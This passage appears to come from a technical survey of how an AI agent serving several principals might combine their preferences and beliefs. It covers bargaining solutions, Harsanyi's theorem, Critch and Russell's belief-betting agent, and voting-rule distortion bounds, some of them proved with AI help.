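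The economist John Harsanyi proposed using an observer's extended preferences, such as a preference for being principal 1 under x, with principal 1's tastes and circumstances, over being principal 3 under y. Harsanyi thought that observers who set aside their own characteristics would all have the same extended preferences, because the same laws explain how anybody's preferences form. But they might still disagree, and it isn't clear what preferences somebody would have left after setting aside everything that distinguishes them from other people.

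A third approach is to use something observable, such as money. Caradonna and Raines (2026) generalise this idea in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. In their theory, people's utilities are comparable if some way of changing outcomes, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Such a change might be adding a pound to everyone's income or increasing everyone's consumption by 1%.

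Money can be a misleading unit for adding up welfare. In one example, two households have an income of 1 and a third has an income of 2. The government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either of two goods. A standard money measure of welfare gives the most weight to the richest household, which spends 80% of its income on the first good, so adding up that measure favours taxing the second good. But the three households' money measures have no common unit. A percentage increase in consumption does work as a unit for all three, and by that measure taxing the first good is better.

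This theory still requires a value judgement, because the agent has to decide which unit matters morally. When people choose among gambles and agree on the best and worst prizes, several units are possible. If the unit is a fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, the sum of utilities is the range-normalised sum. If the unit is a fixed percentage increase in everyone's gain over the worst prize, the sum gives the same ranking as the Nash product. Other units give weighted sums like those in Harsanyi's theorem. There may also be no common unit, because a common unit has to be something everyone wants more of. In the opening example, principals 2 and 3 have exactly opposite preferences, so no change in the probabilities of x, y and z would please them both.

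### Starting from disagreement

Bargaining theory fixes the zero by asking what each person would get if the group failed to agree. In 1950 Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over this disagreement point. Nash showed that no other solution satisfies four conditions:

- Nobody could gain without somebody else losing.
- People in identical positions get the same.
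- Changing anyone's unit or zero makes no difference.
- Removing outcomes that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice.

The proof for two people is short if they can also agree on lotteries. We can rescale their utilities so that the outcome with the highest product of their gains gives each a gain of 1. No available outcome can then give them a total gain above 2, because a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) otherwise would have a higher product. If every division of 2 were available, the first two conditions would require (1, 1). Removing the divisions that aren't available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the fourth condition it is still the choice.

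The fourth condition can have odd effects. Suppose two principals can choose any lottery over outcomes worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), and both get 0 if they don't agree. The Nash solution is (75, 75). If an outcome worth (100, 70) also becomes available, the Nash solution changes to (100, 70), and principal 2 loses 5 even though all the earlier options are still available.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth condition with one that prevents this. Their solution gives both people the same share of the most they could hope to gain, and makes that share as large as possible. In this example, each person's share is 75% before the new outcome is added and about 77% afterwards. But a person's claim then depends on their best possible outcome, even if nobody would seriously consider choosing it. With three or more people, equal shares can also be wasteful. If everyone's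 fallback in the opening example is 0, a lottery can give principals 2 and 3 equal shares only if each gets 73%, and principal 1 then gets at least 80%. Equalising all three shares would mean throwing away some of principal 1's gain without benefiting anyone.

Bargaining solutions favor people who can do well without an agreement. Suppose that principal 3's fallback is 10 units worse than the others'. Principal 3 then gains 11 from x, 15 from y and 13 from z, and the products become 1,100, 630 and 936. The Nash solution among the three options changes from z to x, principal 3's last choice, because principal 3 would be worse off without an agreement. This may be a good prediction of how people would bargain, but it is a poor standard of fairness unless the fallbacks are fair. An agent also has to decide what counts as disagreement, which could be doing nothing, tossing a coin or letting each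 principal act alone.

### The liberal paradox

All these rules rank outcomes only by the welfare they produce. Blackorby and colleagues show that this follows from three conditions that look modest: the rule covers every possible set of welfare functions, satisfies IIA, and ranks two options as equally good whenever everybody is equally well off under both. Under a rule that meets these conditions, promises and rights can affect the ranking only through their effect on welfare.

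Sen's liberal paradox challenges a version of this idea that judges outcomes by people's preferences. In Sen's example, two people, Lewd and Prude, disagree about who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Only Prude reads it | Only Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Only Prude reads it | Only Lewd reads it |

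If people have a right to decide what they read, Lewd's preference should settle whether Lewd or nobody reads the book, so "only Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Similarly, Prude's preference puts "nobody" above "only Prude". But both prefer "only Prude" to "only Lewd", so the Pareto condition requires the group to rank them that way too, which creates a cycle. Sen proved that any rule that satisfies Pareto and lets at least two people each settle one pair of options produces such a cycle on some profile. The conflict doesn't depend on how strongly Lewd and Prude feel, so measuring that wouldn't help.

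Sen concluded that respecting rights may sometimes mean giving up the Pareto condition. This is easier to accept when people agree only because they want to interfere with each other. Prude would read the book just to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd wants to read it but wants even more for Prude to read it. Others have pointed out that the paradox disappears if people don't have such meddlesome preferences. An agent can't choose its principals' preferences, but it could ignore the ones that concern other people's private affairs.

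Blackorby and colleagues suggest a way to answer the paradox while still ranking outcomes by welfare. They take welfare to be how good a person's life is for that person, with liberty and autonomy counted as part of that good, and say that this can differ from what the person prefers. Prude's preference for keeping the book from Lewd doesn't count if Prude's life would go no better as a result. The agent then needs a theory of what is good for people, and its principals may reject that theory.

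Another reply is that Sen's condition misdescribes rights. On this view, a right to choose what you read gives you control over your own action but doesn't determine how society should rank outcomes. If each person decides for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would have preferred that only Prude read it, so the result is still inefficient, but they can try to reach an agreement. This is probably the most practical reply for an agent, which can leave private decisions to each principal and combine their preferences only on matters they share.

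## Combining principals under risk and with different beliefs

The rules in the last section rank outcomes, but an agent usually has to choose between actions that could each have several outcomes. Economists call this "risk" when everyone accepts the same probabilities, as at a roulette table, and "uncertainty" when people have to judge the probabilities for themselves, as at a racecourse. Under risk, there is a strong argument for adding up people's utilities. The argument fails under uncertainty, and one repair leads to an agent that gives less weight to principals whose predictions turn out to be wrong.

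### Harsanyi's theorem

People maximise expected utility if they rank lotteries by the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by probability. To measure these utilities, we can score a person's best outcome 1 and their worst 0. If they are indifferent between getting an outcome y for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, then y has a utility of 0.6. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions maximises expected utility.

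Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied expected utility theory to groups. Suppose that the principals and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever every principal does. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

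For each pair of lotteries p and q, the proof lists how much expected utility each principal would gain from having p instead of q, followed by how much the group would lose. By the Pareto condition, the numbers in a list are never all positive. Mixing two pairs of lotteries mixes their lists in the same proportions, so the lists form a convex set, and a flat boundary separates this set from the region where every number is positive. We can therefore choose a single set of weights, none negative and not all zero, so that the weighted total of every list is at most zero. Swapping p and q reverses every sign in a list, so the total must also be at least zero, which means it is always exactly zero.

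The principals' weighted gains therefore always equal the group's weighted gain. If there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, the group's weight can't be zero, and dividing by it gives U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Suppose principal 1 values x, y and z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and principal 2 values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. Both prefer y to a coin toss between x and z, so the group must too. But y is the group's best option only if principal 1's weight is between 0.5 and 1.75 times principal 2's. Above that range x is best, and below it z is best. The theorem derives a weighted sum without comparing people's welfare, but an agent has to decide how to make that comparison before it can use the sum.

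Harsanyi also argued for equal weights using the observer with extended preferences described in the last section. An observer with an equal chance of being each member of the group would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the observer also needs some attitude to risk, and that equally impartial observers may differ in this attitude.

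### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem justified utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent how people choose between lotteries and needn't measure their welfare. Suppose we could measure welfare independently, and two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Each would rather have a welfare of 36 for certain than an even chance of 0 or 100, because a utility of 6 is better than an average of 5. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks giving both people 36 above giving one of them 100 and the other nothing, because the utilities add up to 12 instead of 10. A utilitarian would prefer the unequal outcome because its total welfare is 100 instead of 72.

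The economist John Weymark added that even using a sum is partly a matter of convention. The squares of everyone's utilities would represent the same preferences, but the group's number would then no longer be a sum of the individuals' numbers.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to close this gap. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Moving a unit of welfare from one person to another leaves the total unchanged, so the loser's weighted utility must fall by as much as the winner's rises, whatever their levels of welfare. If people's welfare can vary independently, this is possible only if everyone's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Anybody who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then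 maximise a weighted sum of welfare. But no such extension exists in the square-root example, so a critic who thinks the example is possible will reject the assumption.

Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is mostly about words. Before decision theory, nobody had said precisely what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning, and there was no earlier one for him to get wrong. But Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

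For an agent, whether the formula should use people's attitudes to gambling to decide who gets what matters more than whether it counts as "utilitarian". In the example, the choice involved no risk, but the two people's caution about lotteries still determined how much inequality between them the group would accept.

### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the group, as opposed to individuals, to maximise expected utility. He criticised the independence axiom, under which replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery equally good. Suppose a government can give an indivisible good to either of two identical people, A and B, and considers the two outcomes equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving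 the good to A. Yet many people would prefer the toss because it gives B a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, replace independence with two conditions on pairs of lotteries that are equally good for the group. The first, which independence also implies, is that a 1/3–2/3 mixture of the two must be as good as a 2/3–1/3 mixture, and likewise for other proportions. The second, which contradicts independence, is that an even mixture must be better than either lottery if some people prefer one and others prefer the other. Together with continuity and a Pareto condition, these lead to a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One example is U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂, which gives 1 if A gets the good for certain and 1.25 if each person has an even chance of getting it.

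This creates a new problem once the coin has landed. If A wins, the outcome scores 1 but another toss scores 1.25, so an agent that looks only at the future would keep tossing. To stop, it has to remember that B has already had a fair chance. Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies.

Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over, and if B cares about the difference, B's utility can reflect it. Harsanyi's formula then ranks the toss higher without any change to the theorem. This is the simpler solution for an agent whose principals care about fair procedures, but it doesn't help if the toss is fairer even when nobody cares about the difference.

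### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that this is essential. If a group combines its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their utilities into one utility function, it can't satisfy the Pareto condition without a dictator. In 1995, Philippe Mongin proved a related result for groups whose members' beliefs and utilities differ enough. If such a group maximises expected utility and satisfies the weak Pareto condition, it must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one member. It can't maximise expected utility and satisfy the strong Pareto condition.

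The reason is easiest to see if the principals can also choose lotteries between plans. Harsanyi's proof still works when each principal calculates expected utility with their own probabilities, so the group must value a plan at a weighted sum of those expectations. Suppose the weights are equal, and principal 1 thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 while principal 2 thinks it is 0.1. Principal 1's utility then counts nine times as much as principal 2's if it rains, and one ninth as much if it stays dry. But a group with a single utility function must weigh the two principals the same way in any weather. Unless their utilities coincide, it can do this only by giving one of them no weight.

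Many economists respond by weakening the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But fighting is worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above 5/6, and this can't be true of both, so at least one of them is mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, though they don't conclude that society should stop it.

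Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such cases "spurious unanimity", because people agree on what to do for conflicting reasons. In his example, everybody in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants foreign goods and people to end the old way of life, and expects that they will. The other group wants to keep the old way of life, and expects the bridge to make life only slightly more convenient. Mongin thinks that an international organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

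Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, and each accepts the unwanted effect to get the one it wants. This extension is less convincing, because nobody is mistaken about what they will get and most political compromises are like this.

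### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto condition to choices where everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities whose weights add up to 1.

The result for utilities comes from Harsanyi's theorem. For beliefs, the proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this step to show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the individual probabilities. Their condition doesn't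 determine either set of weights or rule out negative ones. With equal weights, the group in the duel example gives each man an even chance of winning and values a duel at −4 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel.

Averaging probabilities can go badly wrong when people have different evidence, as an urn example in Mongin's paper shows. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. We ask each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but both must have drawn white balls, so the total is certainly even.

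An agent should therefore ask its principals for their evidence as well as their probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly criticizes the restricted Pareto condition because it can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information.

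In recent work, a group can also hold a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a 2016 result by Eric Danan and colleagues, under which each probability distribution the group considers must be a weighted average of distributions its members consider. If one principal puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the group could keep the range from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of settling on 0.5. The range represents the disagreement more accurately, but the agent then needs another rule for choosing between actions when different probabilities in the range favor different actions.

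Another approach is to combine only the principals' utilities and let the agent use its own probabilities. Mongin objects that the approach's supporters don't say where those probabilities should come from. This is less of a problem when the agent, such as a doctor, knows more than its principals, though the principals may not agree that it knows more.

### An agent that shifts its priorities

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the single set of beliefs and single utility function. It considers principals, such as companies or countries, who jointly choose a policy for an agent before it starts work. The policy specifies what the agent does after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal and at least as good for the rest, when each principal judges by their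 own beliefs.

The agent can choose between policies by lottery, so the expected utilities that the principals can achieve form a convex set. By the same separation argument as before, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + … + wₙEₙ[Uₙ], where Eᵢ is the expectation under principal i's own beliefs. Conversely, if all the weights are positive, every policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal.

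Now consider what the agent should do after a particular series of observations, h. Principal i's expected utility is an average over everything the agent might observe, in which the part for h counts in proportion to Pᵢ(h), the probability that principal i gave to h in view of the agent's earlier actions. What the agent does after seeing h affects only that part. So it should choose the action that maximises the sum of

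wᵢ × Pᵢ(h) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h].

The effective weight of principal i is therefore wᵢPᵢ(h). In the rain example, equal weights become 0.45 and 0.05 after a rainy day, a ratio of 9 to 1. If both principals treat the weather on different days as independent, the ratio after two rainy days is 81 to 1. When everyone has the same beliefs, every weight changes by the same factor, so the agent follows Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights.

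An agent that averages its principals' beliefs also changes how much weight it gives each principal's beliefs after rain. If it started with equal weights, it now gives principal 1's beliefs nine times as much weight as principal 2's when it predicts what will happen next, but it still gives equal weight to what each of them wants. Critch and Russell's agent instead uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal, and gives nine times as much weight to what is good for principal 1.

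This amounts to a bet, because each principal gives up influence in circumstances they think unlikely and gains it in circumstances they think likely. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, whereas an even split gives each of them 20.

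No fixed weights can achieve this, because the robot gives everything to one person only if that person's weight is at least twice the other's. With fixed weights closer than that, it always splits the cake, and with weights further apart, the same person always gets all of it. Small disagreements don't lead to a bet here. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, their weights would be 3 to 2 after either colour, and the robot would split the cake.

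### Testing the idea on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried this in a simple simulation of an agent crossing a grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed its moves always worked. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed the ground was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of going wrong.

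When the ground wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move reduced principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by a fifth. After eight successful moves in a row, this relative weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards principal 1's goal. On slippery ground, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero. A principal who rules out an outcome can therefore lose all influence the first time it happens.

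Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated continuations to estimate how much reward Principal 2, who lost the bet, would expect at each step. This expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The principals therefore need a way to commit in advance, or the bet may collapse once one of them loses.

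The experiment showed how the formula behaves but didn't test whether people would accept it. The agent also had complete models of both principals' beliefs and calculated its policy in advance, so despite the name it didn't have to learn what they believed or wanted.

### Whether the bet is fair

Each principal expects to do better with the bet, so a shared agent that refuses it might be unattractive to them. Critch and Russell worry that countries that can't agree on how a powerful AI system should serve them will race to build rival ones. If allowing bets helps countries share a system, that is a strong reason to allow them.

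But the agreement is a case of spurious unanimity, since it depends on beliefs that can't all be right. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a deal should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single set of beliefs would make it attractive to all of them. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would need the chance of a red cake to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. Ordinary insurance can pass, because a cautious farmer and a large insurer may both gain from a contract even if they agree on the chance of a bad harvest.

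A principal who predicts the weather badly loses influence over everything the agent does afterwards, including matters unrelated to the weather, whereas people who bet on the weather normally risk only a fixed sum. Principals with the least access to good information would tend to lose the most.

The agent also has to find out what its principals believe, and they can sometimes gain by lying. One of the peer reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* suggested that principals would report their beliefs honestly, because accurate predictions earn them influence. In the cake example, however, Alice does better by claiming to be only 50% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, the weights are 5 to 1, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, they are 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to split it. By her true beliefs she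 now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects 18, less than he would get from always splitting the cake.

Critch and Russell make the demanding assumption that the principals know one another's beliefs and no longer want to revise them. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So any remaining disagreement between ideally rational principals must come from different starting probabilities, not different evidence. Real principals often disagree because they have seen different things, and an agent should help them share what they know before it offers them a bet.

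The agent could also limit how far the weights can move. If neither Alice nor Bob could fall below 40% of the total weight, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. Judged by their own beliefs, each would give up 7 units of expected utility to be sure of getting some cake. The limit makes the policy inefficient by Critch and Russell's standard, but another reviewer of their work with Desai thought that people often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one. A limit is most valuable when the principals depend on the agent for things they can't do without.

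## How much welfare is lost when only rankings are known

An agent that wants to maximise total welfare often knows only people's rankings, so it will sometimes choose a worse option than it would with full information. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed measuring this loss by a voting rule's distortion. Distortion is the total welfare of the best option divided by the total welfare of the option the rule picks, in the worst case over all profiles of rankings and all utilities that fit them.

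*A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that no rule can guarantee any fixed ratio without further assumptions. If one principal prefers x and another prefers y, either might care a million times as much as the other. Researchers mostly use two models that limit how much people's stakes can differ.

### When everyone's utilities add up to 1

The older model assumes that utilities are never negative and that each person's utilities add up to 1. Even then, a rule that always names one option can do very badly. Suppose 90 people choose among ten options. They form nine groups of ten, each with a different favourite, and everyone's second choice is x. If the rule picks x, people may value only their favourites, so x is worth nothing. If the rule picks some group's favourite, that group's members may value all ten options equally, at 0.1 each, while the other 80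 people value their own favourite and x at 0.5 each. The rule's choice is then worth 1 in total, and x is worth 41.

With m options, the ratio in this example grows like m², and plurality does about as well as any deterministic rule can. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) uses the fact that the plurality winner is the favourite of at least n/m of the n voters, and that a favourite is worth at least 1/m to each of them. The winner is therefore worth at least n/m² in total. No option can be worth more than n, so the ratio is at most m².

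Lotteries do much better, and the best ones come from a variant of the game behind maximal lotteries. One player names an option, and the other draws k options from a lottery. The first player wins if a random voter prefers the named option to all k draws. A stable k-lottery is the second player's best lottery, and it limits the first player's chance of winning to 1/(k + 1). If the first player also used a lottery and the second player knew it, the second player could guarantee this limit by copying it, because all k + 1 draws would then be equally likely to be the voter's favourite. By the minimax theorem, the second player can do just as well without knowing the first player's lottery. With k = 1, the stable k-lottery is the maximal lottery.

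Suppose the agent in the ten-option example tosses a coin to decide whether to draw from a stable 3-lottery or pick one of the ten options uniformly at random. On average, at most a quarter of the 90 people prefer the best option to all three draws from the stable lottery. The best option is worth at most 1 to each of them, or 22.5 in total. Everyone else likes at least one of the draws at least as much as the best option, so if a single draw is worth S on average, the best option is worth at most 22.5 + 3S. A uniformly random pick is worth 9 on average, so the agent expects (9 + S)/2. The best option is worth less than six times that, compared with 41 times for the deterministic rule.

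With m options and about √m draws, the same argument gives a distortion that grows like √m. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Soroush Ebadian, Anson Kahng, Dominik Peters and Nisarg Shah for the use of stable lotteries in this model. No lottery can improve on √m by more than a constant factor. For example, suppose 100 people rank 100 options and split into ten equal groups with different favourites. Some group's favourite gets at most a 10% chance. If that group values nothing else, and everyone outside it values all the options equally, its favourite gives a total welfare of 10.9 and the lottery gives at most 1.9.

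### When cost is distance

Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues introduced the second model in 2015. It places voters and options at points in a space that the agent can't see. The space could be a town whose residents are choosing a site for a clinic, or a space of political opinions. Each voter ranks the options from nearest to farthest, and an option's distance from a voter measures how bad it is for that voter. Metric distortion is the voters' total distance from the rule's choice divided by their total distance from the best option, again in the worst case.

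An example with two voters shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a total distance less than 3 times the smallest possible. Suppose one voter ranks a first, the other ranks b first, and the rule picks a. The first voter may be midway between the options, a mile from each, and the second may be at b. The total distance is then 1 + 2 = 3 miles to a and 1 + 0 = 1 mile to b. If the rule picks b, the mirror image of this case gives the same ratio. Tossing a coin gives an average total distance of 2 miles in either case.

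Electing a Condorcet winner w guarantees a distortion of at most 3. Let o be the best option and D its distance from w. Anyone who prefers w to o is at least D/2 from o, and at least half the voters prefer w, so the average distance from voters to o is at least D/4. Those who prefer w are no farther from w than from o, and each of the others is at most D farther. The average distance to w therefore exceeds the average distance to o by at most D/2, which is at most twice the average distance to o.

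The difficult cases are those without a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule guarantees 5 because its winner either beats o or beats some option that beats o. Several more sophisticated rules do worse. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) reports that the distortion of ranked pairs and Schulze grows like √m, and that of plurality and Borda grows linearly. In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule that guarantees 2 + √5, or about 4.24, from pairwise vote counts alone. Gkatzelis and colleagues then reached 3 with plurality matching, which uses more of the information in the rankings. Reaching 3 requires this extra information, because *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) proves that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3.1128 from pairwise counts. The same paper gives a rule that guarantees 3.9312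 from those counts.

### Plurality veto

Plurality matching involves a complicated search. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *PLURALITYVETO*, found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the remaining option they like least, and an option drops out when it has no points left. The last option to drop out wins.

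Here is the count for the earlier cycle of nine principals.

| Turn | Points removed | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 principals who rank x, y, z | Two from z | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 principals who rank y, z, x | Two from x, one from z, one from y | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 principals who rank z, x, y | Three from y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner is y, as it was under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze.

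The proof that the rule guarantees 3 is short. Each option loses exactly as many points as it had first places, so we can match each voter v with a voter v′ whose favourite, f, is the option v took a point from, using every voter exactly once as v′. The winner w was still in the race when v took that point, so v likes w at least as much as f. The distance from v to w is therefore at most the distance from v to f, which is at most the length of the route from v to the best option o, then to v′, then to f. Since v′ is at least as close to f as to o, this route is at most the distance from v to o plus twice the distance from v′ to o. Adding these bounds over all voters shows that their total distance to w is at most three times their total distance to o.

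The agent has to ask each voter only two questions, which for 20 options takes at most 10 bits, far fewer than a full ranking requires. But the order of the turns can change the winner. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, D wins if the groups take their turns in the order of the table. E wins if the nine voters who rank D first start, followed by those who rank E first, then B, C and A. The agent could instead treat the voters equally by letting everyone remove points continuously at the same rate. D then wins, although E is the Condorcet winner.

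### What lotteries add

Random dictatorship guarantees 3 − 2/n. The proof is the same as for plurality veto, except that v′ is drawn at random, and the bound is slightly below 3 because v and v′ may be the same person. Maximal lotteries guarantee 3. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no lottery rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126. This ruled out a guarantee of 2, which the coin toss achieves for two voters and which many researchers had hoped some lottery rule would achieve in general. In 2024 they and two colleagues found a rule that guarantees 2.753, the first fixed bound below 3 for any number of voters.

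The gap then shrank quickly. In August 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) achieved a distortion of 2.5 by tossing a coin between a maximal lottery and a lottery based on continuous vetoes. The latter gives each option a probability proportional to its average score during the count. The mixture works because the two lotteries have different worst cases. According to MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion*, Qilin Ye found the same bound independently, and Nisarg Shah reached 2.3282 on August 29. Shah soon improved this to 2.1441, and *Draw, Then Draw* (Shah, 2026) gets 2.13609 from stable lotteries with a random number of draws. Cai and colleagues reached 2.13713 in September and 2.1248 in November.

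Cai and colleagues use a single stable lottery instead of a mixture. They first show that stable 2-lotteries and 3-lotteries guarantee a distortion of at most 7/3. This requires showing that the lottery's expected total distance from the voters exceeds that of the best option, o, by at most 4/3 of o's total distance. The inequality can't hold for each voter separately, because a voter located at o is at distance zero from o but at a positive distance from any option located elsewhere.

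The proof avoids this problem by shifting some of the cost between voters. It gives every option a number, called its potential, that increases with the option's distance from o. To each voter's extra cost, it adds the expected potential of their favourite among k + 1 draws from a stable k-lottery, minus the expected potential of a single draw. These adjustments cancel out across the voters because, when a random voter picks their favourite of the k + 1 draws, each option is chosen with the same probability as in a single draw. A voter at o prefers options near o, so their favourite of several draws tends to have a lower potential than a single draw, and the adjustment reduces their extra cost. With a suitable potential, the inequality then holds for every voter in the worst-case arrangements of distances, and therefore overall.

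An example shows that 7/3 is the exact figure for stable 2-lotteries. Suppose 24 people rank o and three other options, with those three appearing symmetrically in the rankings. Six people rank o first, stand at o, and are two miles from each of the others. The other 18 rank o third. They are one mile from each of their top three options and three miles from their last choice. The lottery that gives each of the three other options a probability of 1/3 is a stable 2-lottery. The expected total distance from the 24 people to the option it picks is 42 miles, compared with 18 miles to o.

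An AI model contributed most of the main ideas in this proof. Cai and colleagues decided to study stable lotteries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 7/3 bound, including the voter-by-voter argument and the potential. It then proved a bound of 2.137 for a wider family of lotteries, which change how much the game rewards an option for ranking high on a ballot. The researchers spent several weeks simplifying the proof. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, found that the best possible bound for this family is about 2.12466 and wrote a Lean proof accurate to within 0.00001. So if some lottery rule achieves 2.1126, it lies outside the family. GPT-5.6 Sol also derived the proofs of Shah's 2.3282 bound, using research directions from Shah.

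Lotteries over many options are hard to explain to principals and hard for them to check. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, November 2026) proves that a lottery over just two options can always achieve a distortion below 3. In general, the guaranteed improvement is extremely small, and no rule limited to two options can guarantee a distortion below 7/3. But if a share r of the voters have the same favourite, a simple formula gives a two-option lottery with a distortion of at most 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²), which is 7/3 when r is one half.

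On the 55 ballots, the formula guarantees about 2.73. It also gives A a 42% chance of winning even though most of the principals rank A last, so a better worst-case guarantee doesn't always mean a more sensible choice.

### Using the guarantees

The two models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same option. In the example with nine groups, x is everybody's second choice and beats every other option by 80 to 10. As a Condorcet winner, it has a metric distortion of at most 3, but its distortion in the other model is infinite. As a compromise, *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* proposes dropping options with far fewer first places than average and then running plurality veto on the rest. This rule's metric distortion can be made as close to 9 as we like, while its distortion in the other model still grows only like m².

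An agent should therefore ask which model fits its principals. The metric model implies that two people who both love x can't differ much about y, since they must be close to each other. This is plausible for the site of a clinic, but not for lunch, where two people may both love pizza even though only one is allergic to fish. The model also assumes that everyone minds a mile of distance equally. If the voter standing at b in the two-voter example minds distance ten times as much as the other, the weighted total distance for a is 21 instead of 3, while the total for b is still 1.

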